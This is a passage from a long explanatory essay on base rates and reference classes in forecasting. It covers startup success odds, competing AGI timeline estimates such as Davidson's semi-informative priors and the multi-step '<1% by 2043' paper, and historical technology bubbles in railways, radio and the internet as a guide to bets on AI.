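Yudkowsky made a broader case against deferring to base rates in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* and a dialogue published with it, "Hero Licensing". In the dialogue, a critic tells him he has no grounds to expect his Harry Potter fan fiction to be unusually popular, because hardly any fan fiction is. Yudkowsky answers that he has specific reasons, including what he knows about writing. The story did become one of the most popular of its kind. He suspects that such critics often object to people aiming above their status and use the statistics as an excuse.

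The book also proposes a way to decide when to trust one's own judgment over other people's. An amateur shouldn't expect to find mispriced shares, because professionals would profit from correcting the price. But Yudkowsky thought he could reasonably judge the Bank of Japan's policy to be mistaken, since its officials gained nothing personally from getting it right.

By this test, Saltmere's founders should be fairly cautious about claiming better odds than their group, because investors can make fortunes by finding good startups that others have missed. In one exception from the book, early investors may reject a company they like if they expect later investors to dislike it. Saltmere might be undervalued for this reason if fish farming is unfashionable. That would make its shares cheaper but also make the company more likely to run out of money.

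One popular story is weak evidence for trusting specific reasons over base rates, because Yudkowsky chose it as an example after it had succeeded. A fair test would include every project whose author felt equally sure. Hanson asked for a similar test in his debates with Yudkowsky. He wanted a record of what each style of reasoning had implied about past questions and which had turned out right, and said he would defer to it. Until he saw such a record, he doubted that reasoning from causes would do better than comparison with similar cases.

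Both positions are consistent with Bayes' rule, since the base rate sets the starting odds and specific reasons change them. They differ on how large a likelihood ratio a person's own reasons can have. The common career traits in VCBench have ratios between about two and four. Saltmere's founders would need a ratio of about 207 to raise a 1.9% chance of an outlier success to 80%.

### Whether AI has made the old rates obsolete

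A newer argument is that past success rates no longer apply to anyone. The LessWrong post *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* argues that these rates come from founders who had to write all the code, design the marketing and answer customers themselves. The post concludes that founders should be far more ambitious, since AI can now do much of this work. It also predicts that the opportunity will be brief, because AI may soon no longer need founders.

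A mathematician replied that AI tools sped up their own work by 1.25 times at best. That estimate is from about 2025, and the tools have improved enormously since. But even a very large speedup would not necessarily raise a startup's chance of success. Saltmere's competitors have the same tools, and the number of fish farms that need sensors hasn't changed. The post accepts that a startup can still find no customers, and claims mainly that the best outcomes have become much better. If that's right, the payoff *M* in the break-even rule would rise more than the probability *p*.

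Better evidence would come from comparing startups founded before and after capable AI tools appeared, at the same age and with the same definition of success. The comparison would have to include every startup. If AI makes companies cheaper to start, many more people will try, and the number of successes could double while the success rate falls. It should also measure success by revenue or profitable sales, because an investment boom can make startups look like outlier successes through fundraising alone.

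Even if founders who use AI heavily succeed more often, AI may not be the reason, because the most capable founders may have adopted it first. An accelerator could test whether AI helps by giving a random half of its companies extra AI tools and training. It could compare early results, such as sales, after two years, but the effect on outlier successes will take much longer to measure, because few startups founded since 2023 have reached an exit.

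## Estimating the chance of something that has never been done

Saltmere's founders can compare themselves with thousands of earlier startups, a few of which succeeded, but people who try to build something unprecedented have no earlier successes to count. Nobody had flown a powered aeroplane by 1902, so the base rate of success was zero. A forecaster who relied on that rate would have ruled out the Wright brothers' flight the following year.

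Artificial general intelligence (AGI) poses the same problem. The term roughly means AI that can do virtually any mental work as well as a person, and researchers have been trying to build it since the 1950s. Two forecasts from the early 2020s took opposite approaches. One put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 8%, and the other put the chance of a more demanding version by 2043 at 0.4%.

### Laplace's rule of succession

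The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen every day so far. Dividing successes by trials gives a 100% chance that it will rise tomorrow, even if the person has seen only three sunrises. Laplace's rule of succession gives a more cautious answer. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

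(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

This comes to 4/5 after three sunrises and 99.9% after a thousand. The rule follows from the assumption that, before the first trial, every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that this has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The rule is a special case of the one that moved the farm-sensor companies' 20% toward a wider rate. Here the wider rate is 50%, and it is given the weight of only two cases.

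Tom Davidson applied the rule to AGI in a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. The field of AI is usually dated to a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. Laplace's rule therefore gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. This simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 20%.

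That figure is hard to take seriously, because the same rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on what counts as a trial. It is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials, though the research is the same.

Counting trials in months instead of years barely changes the forecast for 2036, because the long record of failures now outweighs the two imaginary cases. The start date and the definition of a trial matter much more. Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose to 43% when he started the count in 2000 and fell to 7% when he started it in 1800. It was 71% when he treated each year of work by one researcher as a trial.

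### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's remedy was to replace the assumption of a 50% chance at the start with a more realistic one. He imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956 and received a report once a year on how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet. What should that person believe in 2021? The answer is a prior, meaning a probability to hold before looking at more detailed evidence. Davidson calls it semi-informative because it uses a little outside knowledge. A forecaster has to choose four things:

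1. A start date. Failure to build AGI before this date is little evidence about how hard it is. Davidson mainly uses 1956.
2. A unit of trial, such as a calendar year.
3. A first-trial probability, 1/*N*, which is the chance that the very first trial succeeds.
4. A number of virtual successes, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson prefers one.

With one virtual success, the first-trial probability works like a record of one success in *N* imaginary trials. After *n* real failures the record is one success in *N* + *n*, so the next trial has a 1/(*N* + *n*) chance of success and an (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*) chance of failure. If it fails, the chance that the following trial also fails is (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1), and so on. When a forecaster multiplies *m* of these fractions together, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, and the result is (*N* +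 *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). The chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is 1 minus this, or

*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

For *N* = 300, with 64 failures by the end of 2020 and 16 years to come, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, or about 4%.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 50 years of research | Chance of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 |
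|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 98% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 34% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 14% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 4.8% | 1.5% |

So the result depends mainly on *N*, which Davidson had to estimate from other classes of project.

| Class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
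| Past technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class, Davidson lists 11 successful research efforts, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he lowers the odds and conservatively gives AGI a 25% chance within 100 years of sustained work. Setting 100/(*N* + 99) equal to 25% gives an *N* of about 300, which means a first-trial probability of about 1/300.

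Applying a first-trial probability for AGI to every transformative technology under development in 2020 is a check against absurd results. The check assumes that scientific fields were pursuing about ten such technologies, with fewer than one success expected in two decades. A probability that looks modest for AGI would predict too many successes if it applied to all ten.

Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He thought all four arguments were fairly weak and that a reasonable person could differ from his estimate by a factor of three or more. The reference class problem arises here too, except that none of these classes contains an earlier attempt at the same thing.

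The other choices matter less. Halving the number of virtual successes lowers the central estimate from 4.2% to 3.6%, and using ten raises it to 5.1%. A start date of 2000 gives 4.8%. A start date of 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate work since then, would reduce the estimate to 0.2%. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, and giving the ancient years correspondingly less weight brings the estimate back to about 3%.

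The 64 years of failure to build AGI reduce the chance of success in the next year only from 1/300 to 1/364. Someone who already expected AGI to be hard should not be very surprised that it has not been built after more than six decades. Anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% would have had to expect, before the research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Counting researchers and computing power

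Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore also tried counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as one trial. American research as a whole had grown by about 4.3% a year, and he estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year.

A field that grows at 11% a year goes through about 2.5 times as many 1% increases each year as one that grows at 4.3%. At the faster rate, the 64 years up to 2020 count as about 159 years of growth at 4.3%, and the next 16 count as about 40. The formula gives 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%. Faster growth adds past failures, which lower the estimate, and future attempts, which raise it, but with *N* at 300 the extra future attempts have the larger effect.

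In a third version, each trial is a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system. By Davidson's estimates, computing power became 100 billion times cheaper between 1956 and 2020, while spending on the largest system rose from a nominal $1 to the $4.6 million that the language model GPT-3 cost. The most computing power used on one system therefore grew by nearly 18 powers of ten. He expected it to grow by another 3.3 powers of ten by 2036 if the largest system then cost $100 million, which gave a 7% chance of AGI by then. If the system cost $100 billion, he expected growth of 6.3 powers of ten, which gave a 13% chance. Comparisons with the computation in human brains and in evolution gave higher figures, and his overall estimate for this version was 15%.

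Davidson started with equal weight on the three units and a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of the versions in which AGI was most likely to arrive before 2020. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18% across plausible inputs.

A prior like this is only a starting point. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky treats it as a burden of proof, like the one facing a founder who claims to be building the next Google. He put the chance of AI that could automate scientific progress at about 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100, compared with Davidson's 13% and 20% for AGI. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of seven or eight would close those gaps, far below the 207 that Saltmere's founders needed.

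### Multiplying the required steps

Davidson also considered that AGI might need several separate breakthroughs. He kept the chance of success in the first 100 years the same and found that the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% with one breakthrough to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Early success is less likely when more breakthroughs are needed, so more of the fixed 100-year chance falls in later decades.

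Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, also divided the problem into parts, but they estimated the chance of each part directly and multiplied the results. Their version of AGI had to be able to do nearly any human task, including physical ones, for no more than $25 an hour. They put the chance of finding the necessary algorithms by 2043 at 60%, of training AI on such tasks quickly enough at 40%, of getting the running cost low enough at 16%, and of producing enough chips and power at 46%. Multiplying these four estimates gives 1.8%. Six more steps, including avoiding events that would derail the work, lower the chance to 0.4%.

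The approach resembles the argument about the startup with 21 separate ways to fail. It has a reasonable basis, since people who plan projects tend to overlook how many things have to go right, but it can go wrong in several ways.

The steps may depend on one another. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%, according to *Multiple stage fallacy*. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chances in the later stages should rise. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's view that Silver was probably still picturing the weaker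 candidate of August 2015.

A low forecast in August could still have been reasonable, since Trump's nomination surprised many people. Multiplying probabilities is also valid if each one assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that their steps were "massively correlated" and replied that they had allowed for this. Without progress on the earlier steps, they would have put the chance of producing enough chips far below 46%.

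"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" puts the chance at 0.4%, and it is hard to tell whether that figure allows enough for the way the steps depend on one another. One reader pointed out to Ted Sanders, who co-wrote the paper, that the technical steps had only about a 1% chance of succeeding before 2043, so if they did succeed, it would probably be at the last minute. That would leave little time for anything to derail AGI, so the risk of derailment should be much lower than estimated. This is a good criticism, but even if nothing could derail the work, the overall chance would rise only to about 1%.

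The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the more damaging objection that the forecast ignored other routes to AGI. He compared the forecast to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities, each following a bell curve, will be above average. The true chance is one half, but someone who assumes that all five must be above average would get (1/2)^5, or about 3%. Similarly, unusually efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips, and AI that was good at research could speed up the remaining steps even if it could not yet do physical work.

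Sanders answered that he and his coauthor had multiplied conditional probabilities, not separate ones. Conditional probabilities account for steps that tend to succeed together, but they leave out cases in which a step fails and AGI arrives anyway. The objection is stronger for some steps than for others. A running cost below $25 an hour is part of what they were forecasting, so that step is always required. A new way of training AI on physical tasks is easier to do without, and Sanders accepted that AI might first become excellent at AI research and learn the other tasks afterwards.

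Multiplying the chances of many steps also tends to give a small number, even when each step is likely. Ten steps with a 90% chance each have a combined chance of 35%. At 80% each it is 11%, and at 60% it is 0.6%. The 0.4% estimate corresponds to an average of about 58% per step. If the true chance of every step were a quarter higher, a small error for this kind of guess, the average would be 72% and the total 3.7%, or nine times as high. People are reluctant to say 95% about anything uncertain, so a forecaster can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps.

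Sanders defended the 0.4% estimate as a product of modesty. The estimates for individual steps ranged from 16% to 95%, and he thought the people who called AGI likely were the ones claiming to be sure of a great deal. But together, the ten estimates implied 99.6% confidence that transformative AGI would not arrive by 2043. A forecaster who is unsure about every step should also be unsure whether the list of steps is right, and that doubt alone could easily justify a probability above 0.4%.

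Christiano doubted that the method would have done well on past technologies and asked about Sanders' record in forecasting tournaments. Sanders mentioned questions about the efficiency of a new type of solar cell and when Amazon would offer drone delivery, among others. Those questions are mostly about single events or measurements, so doing well on them is little evidence of skill at estimates that multiply the probabilities of ten steps. Sanders attributed his success to common sense, time and luck.

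### Evidence that neither method used

Both forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson deliberately ignored how capable AI had become, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote in 2023, when GPT-4 was new. In the calendar-year version of Davidson's method, the six years since 2020 count as six more failures. With *N* = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is now 10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1), or 2.6%. The chance has fallen partly because less time is left, but no achievement short of AGI could have raised it.

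Davidson knew this was a weakness. In 2021 he thought the missing evidence would lower the forecast for the next few years, because the best AI systems were nowhere near AGI. Since then, such evidence has mostly supported raising the forecast.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of results. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most forecasters on the same panel, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

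The largest errors were in mathematics. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a 2024 survey in which the median answer for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

These results are less independent than they look, because a single trend that was faster than expected would make all the forecasts of test scores wrong in the same direction. Eighteen months is also a short time. Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none.

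METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from these figures that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

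If AI speeds up the work of building better AI, 2027 may bring much more progress than 2020 did. Davidson's versions based on researchers and computing power allow for growth in those two inputs, but not for AI that does the research.

### Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Forecasts now range from 2027 to the next century, partly because they concern different events.

| Forecast | Event | Estimate | Source |
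|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 | Sarma and colleagues |
| The same researchers | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Prediction markets and models based on computing power, early 2026 | AGI, variously defined | Central estimates in the 2030s | Sarma and colleagues |
| Experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
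| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same event | Median 2047, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Some leaders of AI laboratories, early 2026 | AGI | Within one to four years | Sarma and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |

The first two rows come from one survey. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that the two medians are 69 years apart even though the questions sound similar. Rewording the same question can also move answers by 10 to 15 years. Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, because people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still often disagree about timing.

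The medians of 2050 and 2047 are from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asked an unusually demanding question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AI would have to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It would also have to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A single occupation where AI fell short would delay the date, and so would a panel that was slow to agree.

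Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the typical panellist thought 80% likely. The middle half of the experts' dates ran from 2039 to 2065. Combining these figures gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and an overall chance that reaches 50% in about 2057 rather than 2050. These results are approximate because the calculation mixes medians of different answers. The same panel expects AI to have very large effects on society by 2040, well before either median date.

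Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts were out of date almost immediately. The experts predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel also answered before the Millennium Prize result and METR's report on Anthropic, so its dates might well be earlier if it answered today.

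Laboratory leaders have a reason to be optimistic, since they raise money on the promise of rapid progress. They also see unreleased models before anyone else does. In Todd's comparison they were only slightly too optimistic, and advances they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. Stretching their AGI forecasts of one to four years in the same way would give a range of one to 12 years. This correction is very rough, because AGI is a much larger step than the advances they had predicted.

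Lifland and colleagues expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company in 2027 would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They based this partly on several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. The extrapolations use much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The group's previous model also failed to predict the acceleration they now rely on.

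### When direct evidence should replace the prior

Davidson's method suits a person who knows only how much effort has gone into AI and that this effort has not yet produced AGI. Anyone who follows the field in 2026 knows more than that. Epoch AI noted in 2022 that the method makes little sense when people know what fraction of the way to the goal they have come. Nobody knows that fraction for AGI, but test scores and the length of tasks that AI can complete are at least partial measures of it, and a count of years without AGI leaves out these measures.

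Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster who starts with a 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036 would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 37 to reach 50%. Starting from 0.4%, they would need a ratio of about 250. A very small prior can therefore keep a forecaster from changing their mind for years, which is a good reason to distrust a prior that came from multiplying ten guesses.

For Saltmere, an investor could estimate the likelihood ratio of repeat orders by counting how many failed startups had them. There is no such count for AGI, because no earlier technology has solved famous mathematical problems, whether or not it went on to match people at everything else, so the ratio has to come from an argument about how AI works.

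A sceptic can reasonably argue that AI solving a Millennium Prize problem would be weak evidence that AGI is near. Sanders observed that AI learns quickly when a computer can simulate the task and score the result, as in the board game Go, and much more slowly when it has to learn from the real world, as in driving. Computers can check many mathematical proofs, so AI might become superb at mathematics long before it could do most jobs. On that view, the Millennium Prize result would be nearly as likely whether AGI was five years away or thirty. Faster AI research is harder to dismiss as evidence, because it would help with whatever obstacles remain.

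Direct evidence should replace the prior when it measures progress toward the same goal and would probably have looked different if the goal were still far off. It should count for more once people have used it to make forecasts and checked the results. Evidence from AI research now meets the first condition reasonably well, but forecasters have checked their predictions only over short periods. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The prediction of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 will be an unusually clear test. If they have not appeared by 2028 and nobody has deliberately slowed AI development, forecasters should predict later dates, but they should not return to 2.6%, because that would ignore everything AI had learned to do since 2020.

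## What past transformative technologies imply for bets on AI

A correct forecast of when AI will match people at nearly all work would not tell an investor whether to buy shares in an AI company. Many shareholders in railways and early internet companies lost their money on technologies that went on to change the world. A "bet on AI" can mean at least four different things:

1. The technology works, so AI can do what its developers say it will.
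2. It transforms society as much as electricity did, or more.
3. Investors as a group profit, after counting the money they put into companies that fail.
4. Investors in one particular company profit.

Bets on whether AI will transform society, whether investors will profit, and whether a particular company will succeed each need their own reference class. Past inventions that worked can show how often a working technology transforms society. Investors' profits also depend on the price they pay, so past investment booms are a better guide to those. A single company is best compared with its competitors, most of which may fail even in a boom that pays well on average.

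The four bets do not each depend on the one before, so multiplying their probabilities together would be a mistake. Saltmere's investors could do very well without the company changing anything outside fish farming. One company can also profit while investors as a group lose. Goldfarb and Kirsch (2019) note in *Bubbles and Crashes* that suppliers such as the network equipment maker Cisco prospered for a time during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when few of the new internet companies made any profit.

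### Railways, the internet and radio

American railway companies borrowed heavily in the nineteenth century to build new lines, and eventually they offered more bonds than investors wanted to buy. Many railways went bankrupt, one of the biggest banks in New York failed, and the financial panic of 1873 followed, as EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) recounts. The bondholders had correctly expected the country to need railways, which still became one of the foundations of the American economy, but they overestimated how many it needed at once.

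The internet followed a similar course. The Nasdaq Composite, a stock index with many technology companies, closed at 1,005 the day the browser company Netscape went public in August 1995. It peaked at 5,132 in March 2000 and fell to 1,185 by September 2002, a loss of 77%. Adjusted for inflation, it did not regain its peak until January 2018.

The online toy shop eToys did much worse than the index. In February 2000 investors valued it at $7.7 billion, 35% more than the established chain Toys "R" Us, although eToys took in as much revenue in all of 1999 as Toys "R" Us did in a day. It closed in March 2001. Its chief executive had expected traditional shops to disappear, and Toys "R" Us did go bankrupt in 2018, but Goldfarb and Kirsch report that it lost to Walmart and Amazon. Investors in eToys therefore lost money even though they were partly right about the future of shopping.

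How well internet investors did as a group depends on when they bought and how long they held. Someone who bought the Nasdaq index on Netscape's first day of trading and sold near the bottom in 2002 gained 18% in seven years, roughly the same as inflation. Someone who bought at the peak in 2000 and never sold had gained about 6% a year before dividends by December 4, 2026, when the index stood at 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (December 2026). But the companies in the index change over time, so its recovery did not help people who had invested in companies that failed, such as eToys.

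Investors in radio did even worse. Shares in RCA, the leading American radio company, rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. Even counting dividends, they did not recover until the 1960s, when the company made most of its money from television.

Television had many of the features that tend to cause bubbles, but its share prices rose without collapsing. In an interview with Federal News Network, Kirsch suggested that investors had learned from radio how such a business could make money.

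| Technology | Worked | Transformed society | Investors as a group | One company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American railways | Yes | Yes | Heavy losses in 1873 | Many railways went bankrupt |
| Internet | Yes | Yes | Lost 77% from the 2000 peak to 2002 | eToys closed, Amazon grew |
| Radio | Yes | Yes | Heavy losses after 1929 | RCA fell 97% from its peak |
| Television | Yes | Yes | No crash after the rise | RCA eventually recovered |

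### How often innovations come with bubbles

These are famous cases, so they may not be typical. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) looked for bubbles, meaning rapid price rises followed by declines, in the share prices of companies behind 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000, and found them in 73% of cases. Bubbles were larger for innovations that, like AI, were more radical, were better known to the public, and could gain value from other products, as smartphones did from apps.

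Yet investors who bought shares in these companies before the bubble and held them through the crash beat the market. This is weaker evidence about how investors did as a group, because the companies typically sold new shares during the bubble, and they raised more money in larger bubbles.

Suppose a company's shares start at $100, reach $300 and end at $120. An investor who held one throughout gains 20%. But if the company sells one new share at $300 for each original share, investors pay $400 for every two shares, which end up worth $240. Together they lose 40%, even though the share price ended higher than it started.

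The 73% from Sorescu and colleagues is the share of innovations that produced bubbles, not the chance that a technology boom will end in a crash. An investor in the middle of a boom needs to know how often booms end in crashes. The economist William Goetzmann measured this for 42 national stock markets from 1900 to 2014. After a market had at least doubled within three years, a crash wiped out the gains 10% of the time, according to PBS's *With market bubbles, what goes up doesn't always come down*. Whole markets are steadier than single industries, so 10% is probably too low for technology shares.

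Goldfarb and Kirsch wanted to know why some technologies have bubbles and others do not. They compared 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, and their definition of a bubble is narrower. A rise and fall in prices counts only if many inexperienced investors joined in and a popular story about the technology encouraged them. They name four causes, which make a bubble more likely but don't guarantee one:

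- Uncertainty about which companies will profit from the technology, and how.
- Companies devoted to that one technology, whose shares the public can buy.
- Narratives that lead many investors to expect the same future.
- Novice investors, who may think they understand a business because they use its product.

Insulin had dramatic effects on children's health, but Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation in it. Their most useful comparison is of the same electric lighting system in two cities that differed in who could buy shares and on what terms. In 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland with arc lamps. Wealthy local businessmen financed his company, its shares seldom changed hands, and there was no bubble. In London, small investors could trade easily and had up to two weeks to pay, and in 1882 Brush's system became part of a bubble in electricity shares.

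AI in 2026 clearly meets the conditions of uncertainty and strong narratives. Some companies also depend on it almost completely. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, earned $75.2 billion of its $81.6 billion in revenue from data centres in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year. Novice investors are harder to identify. Much of the money comes from large technology companies with decades of experience, though nobody has sold AI on this scale before, just as nobody had built an internet business before the dot-com boom.

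Recognising a bubble afterwards is much easier than predicting when it will burst. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) offers an explanation of bubbles that doesn't depend on investors being irrational. While only a few companies use a new technology, shareholders can protect themselves against its failure by owning shares in many other companies. Once the whole economy is about to adopt it, they can no longer spread that risk. They then demand a higher return for bearing it and pay less for shares, so prices can fall just as the technology succeeds.

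Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, doubt that this explains real bubbles. They show that the original model produces a bubble only if the date of adoption is fixed in advance, and they found no sign of the mechanism in the dot-com boom. If they are right, foolishness becomes a more likely explanation for past bubbles, but investors still have no good way to tell when the next one will end.

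### How much of the value innovators keep

Investors can also lose because the benefits of a technology go to its users. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004). Almost all the rest reached customers through lower prices. The innovators' share was about 7% in the first year, then shrank by 20% a year as competitors copied them, patents expired and better products appeared. At that rate it falls to 2.3% after five years and less than 1% after ten.

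The 2.2% covers only profits beyond the normal return on an investment of that risk. Such a small share means that innovation overall earned investors little more than other investments would have, not that they lost money. This fits the ordinary long-run returns of venture capital. The share also varies widely around the average. Drug companies with strong patents may keep a large part of the value they create, while weather forecasters keep almost none because anyone can use their knowledge.

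Nordhaus applied the estimate to the dot-com boom. If computer, software and telecommunications companies kept 90% of the value from their faster progress, their stock should have gained about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they kept only the fraction that innovators had kept in the past, the gain should have been about $400 billion. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy Revised*, blames the bubble on what he calls the alchemist fallacy. An alchemist who learned to turn lead into gold would be rich only until others learned to do it too and gold became cheap.

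An AI company might keep more than 2.2% of the value it creates if few competitors can afford to train comparable models. It might keep less if customers can easily switch to a cheaper model. EconoFact warns that AI could become a commodity, in which case the companies that use it would gain more than those that sell it. Suppose an investor correctly forecasts how much value AI will create, but expects AI companies to keep 20% of it when they will keep only 2%. The investor's estimate of their profit above the normal return will be ten times too high.

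Society may gain from investments that disappoint investors. Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimate that the social benefits of innovation are many times its cost, even on conservative assumptions. The economist Randall Morck argues that innovation usually gets too little money and that manias help make up the shortage, though those who invest last earn low returns. *The Bubble Triangle* cites the venture capitalist William Janeway's view that several useful technologies would not exist without bubbles.

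But a bubble can also set a technology back. After the London crash, Parliament passed a law that slowed the spread of electric lighting. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that London stayed dark well into the 1890s, while Paris and New York had lights.

### The missing disappointments

Both bubble studies started from lists of major innovations. A technology usually gets onto such a list because it turned out to matter, so the lists leave out most of the technologies that people wrongly expected to be just as important. Goldfarb and Kirsch took their list from research on which innovations drove long waves of economic growth. It includes the rotary engine, which never replaced the ordinary car engine, but one or two such cases can't show how often technologies fall short of high expectations.

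A list made this way can't be used to estimate the chance that a promising technology will transform society, because it mostly contains those that did. It may also make investors' returns look too good. If 51 successful innovations returned an average of 20%, and 51 disappointing ones lost an average of 80%, the average for all of them would be a loss of 30%.

A better reference class would start with forecasts made before anyone knew the result. A researcher could read the newspapers and business magazines of 1900, 1930, 1960 and 1990, list every technology that forecasters said would change society, and count how many had done so thirty years later. To avoid hindsight bias, the researcher would have to settle the list and the definition of success before counting. Neither bubble study did this. Davidson's estimate of about ten transformative technologies under development in 2020 comes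 closer, but nobody will be able to count the successes for decades.

One case is the technology writer George Gilder's prediction in late 2000 that fibre-optic cable would transform culture, economics and politics "far more thoroughly than the computer age did" (Bloomberg, *‘I Believe It’s a Bubble’*, 2025). Fibre now carries most internet traffic, so Gilder was right that it would matter, though it's hard to argue that it mattered more than computers. His timing was terrible for investors, because telecommunications shares crashed along with the dot-coms.

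Predictions of bubbles are hard to judge when they have no deadline. When *Bubbles and Crashes* came out in 2019, Goldfarb told Maryland Today that a bubble was "certainly" forming in machine learning, the technology behind modern AI. Anyone who avoided AI shares for that reason would have missed the boom that followed the release of ChatGPT in 2022, but Goldfarb could still turn out to be right because he didn't give a date.

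Even a complete list of past forecasts would probably be too broad a reference class for AI in 2026. It would include many technologies that never worked or never found paying customers, whereas AI already works and has paying customers. The closest comparison is with technologies that had reached the same stage, though some of those disappointed too. Canals worked and attracted plenty of traffic, but railways made many of them redundant within decades. EconoFact suggests that a different kind of AI could do the same to today's language models.

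### How forecasters rate AI's importance

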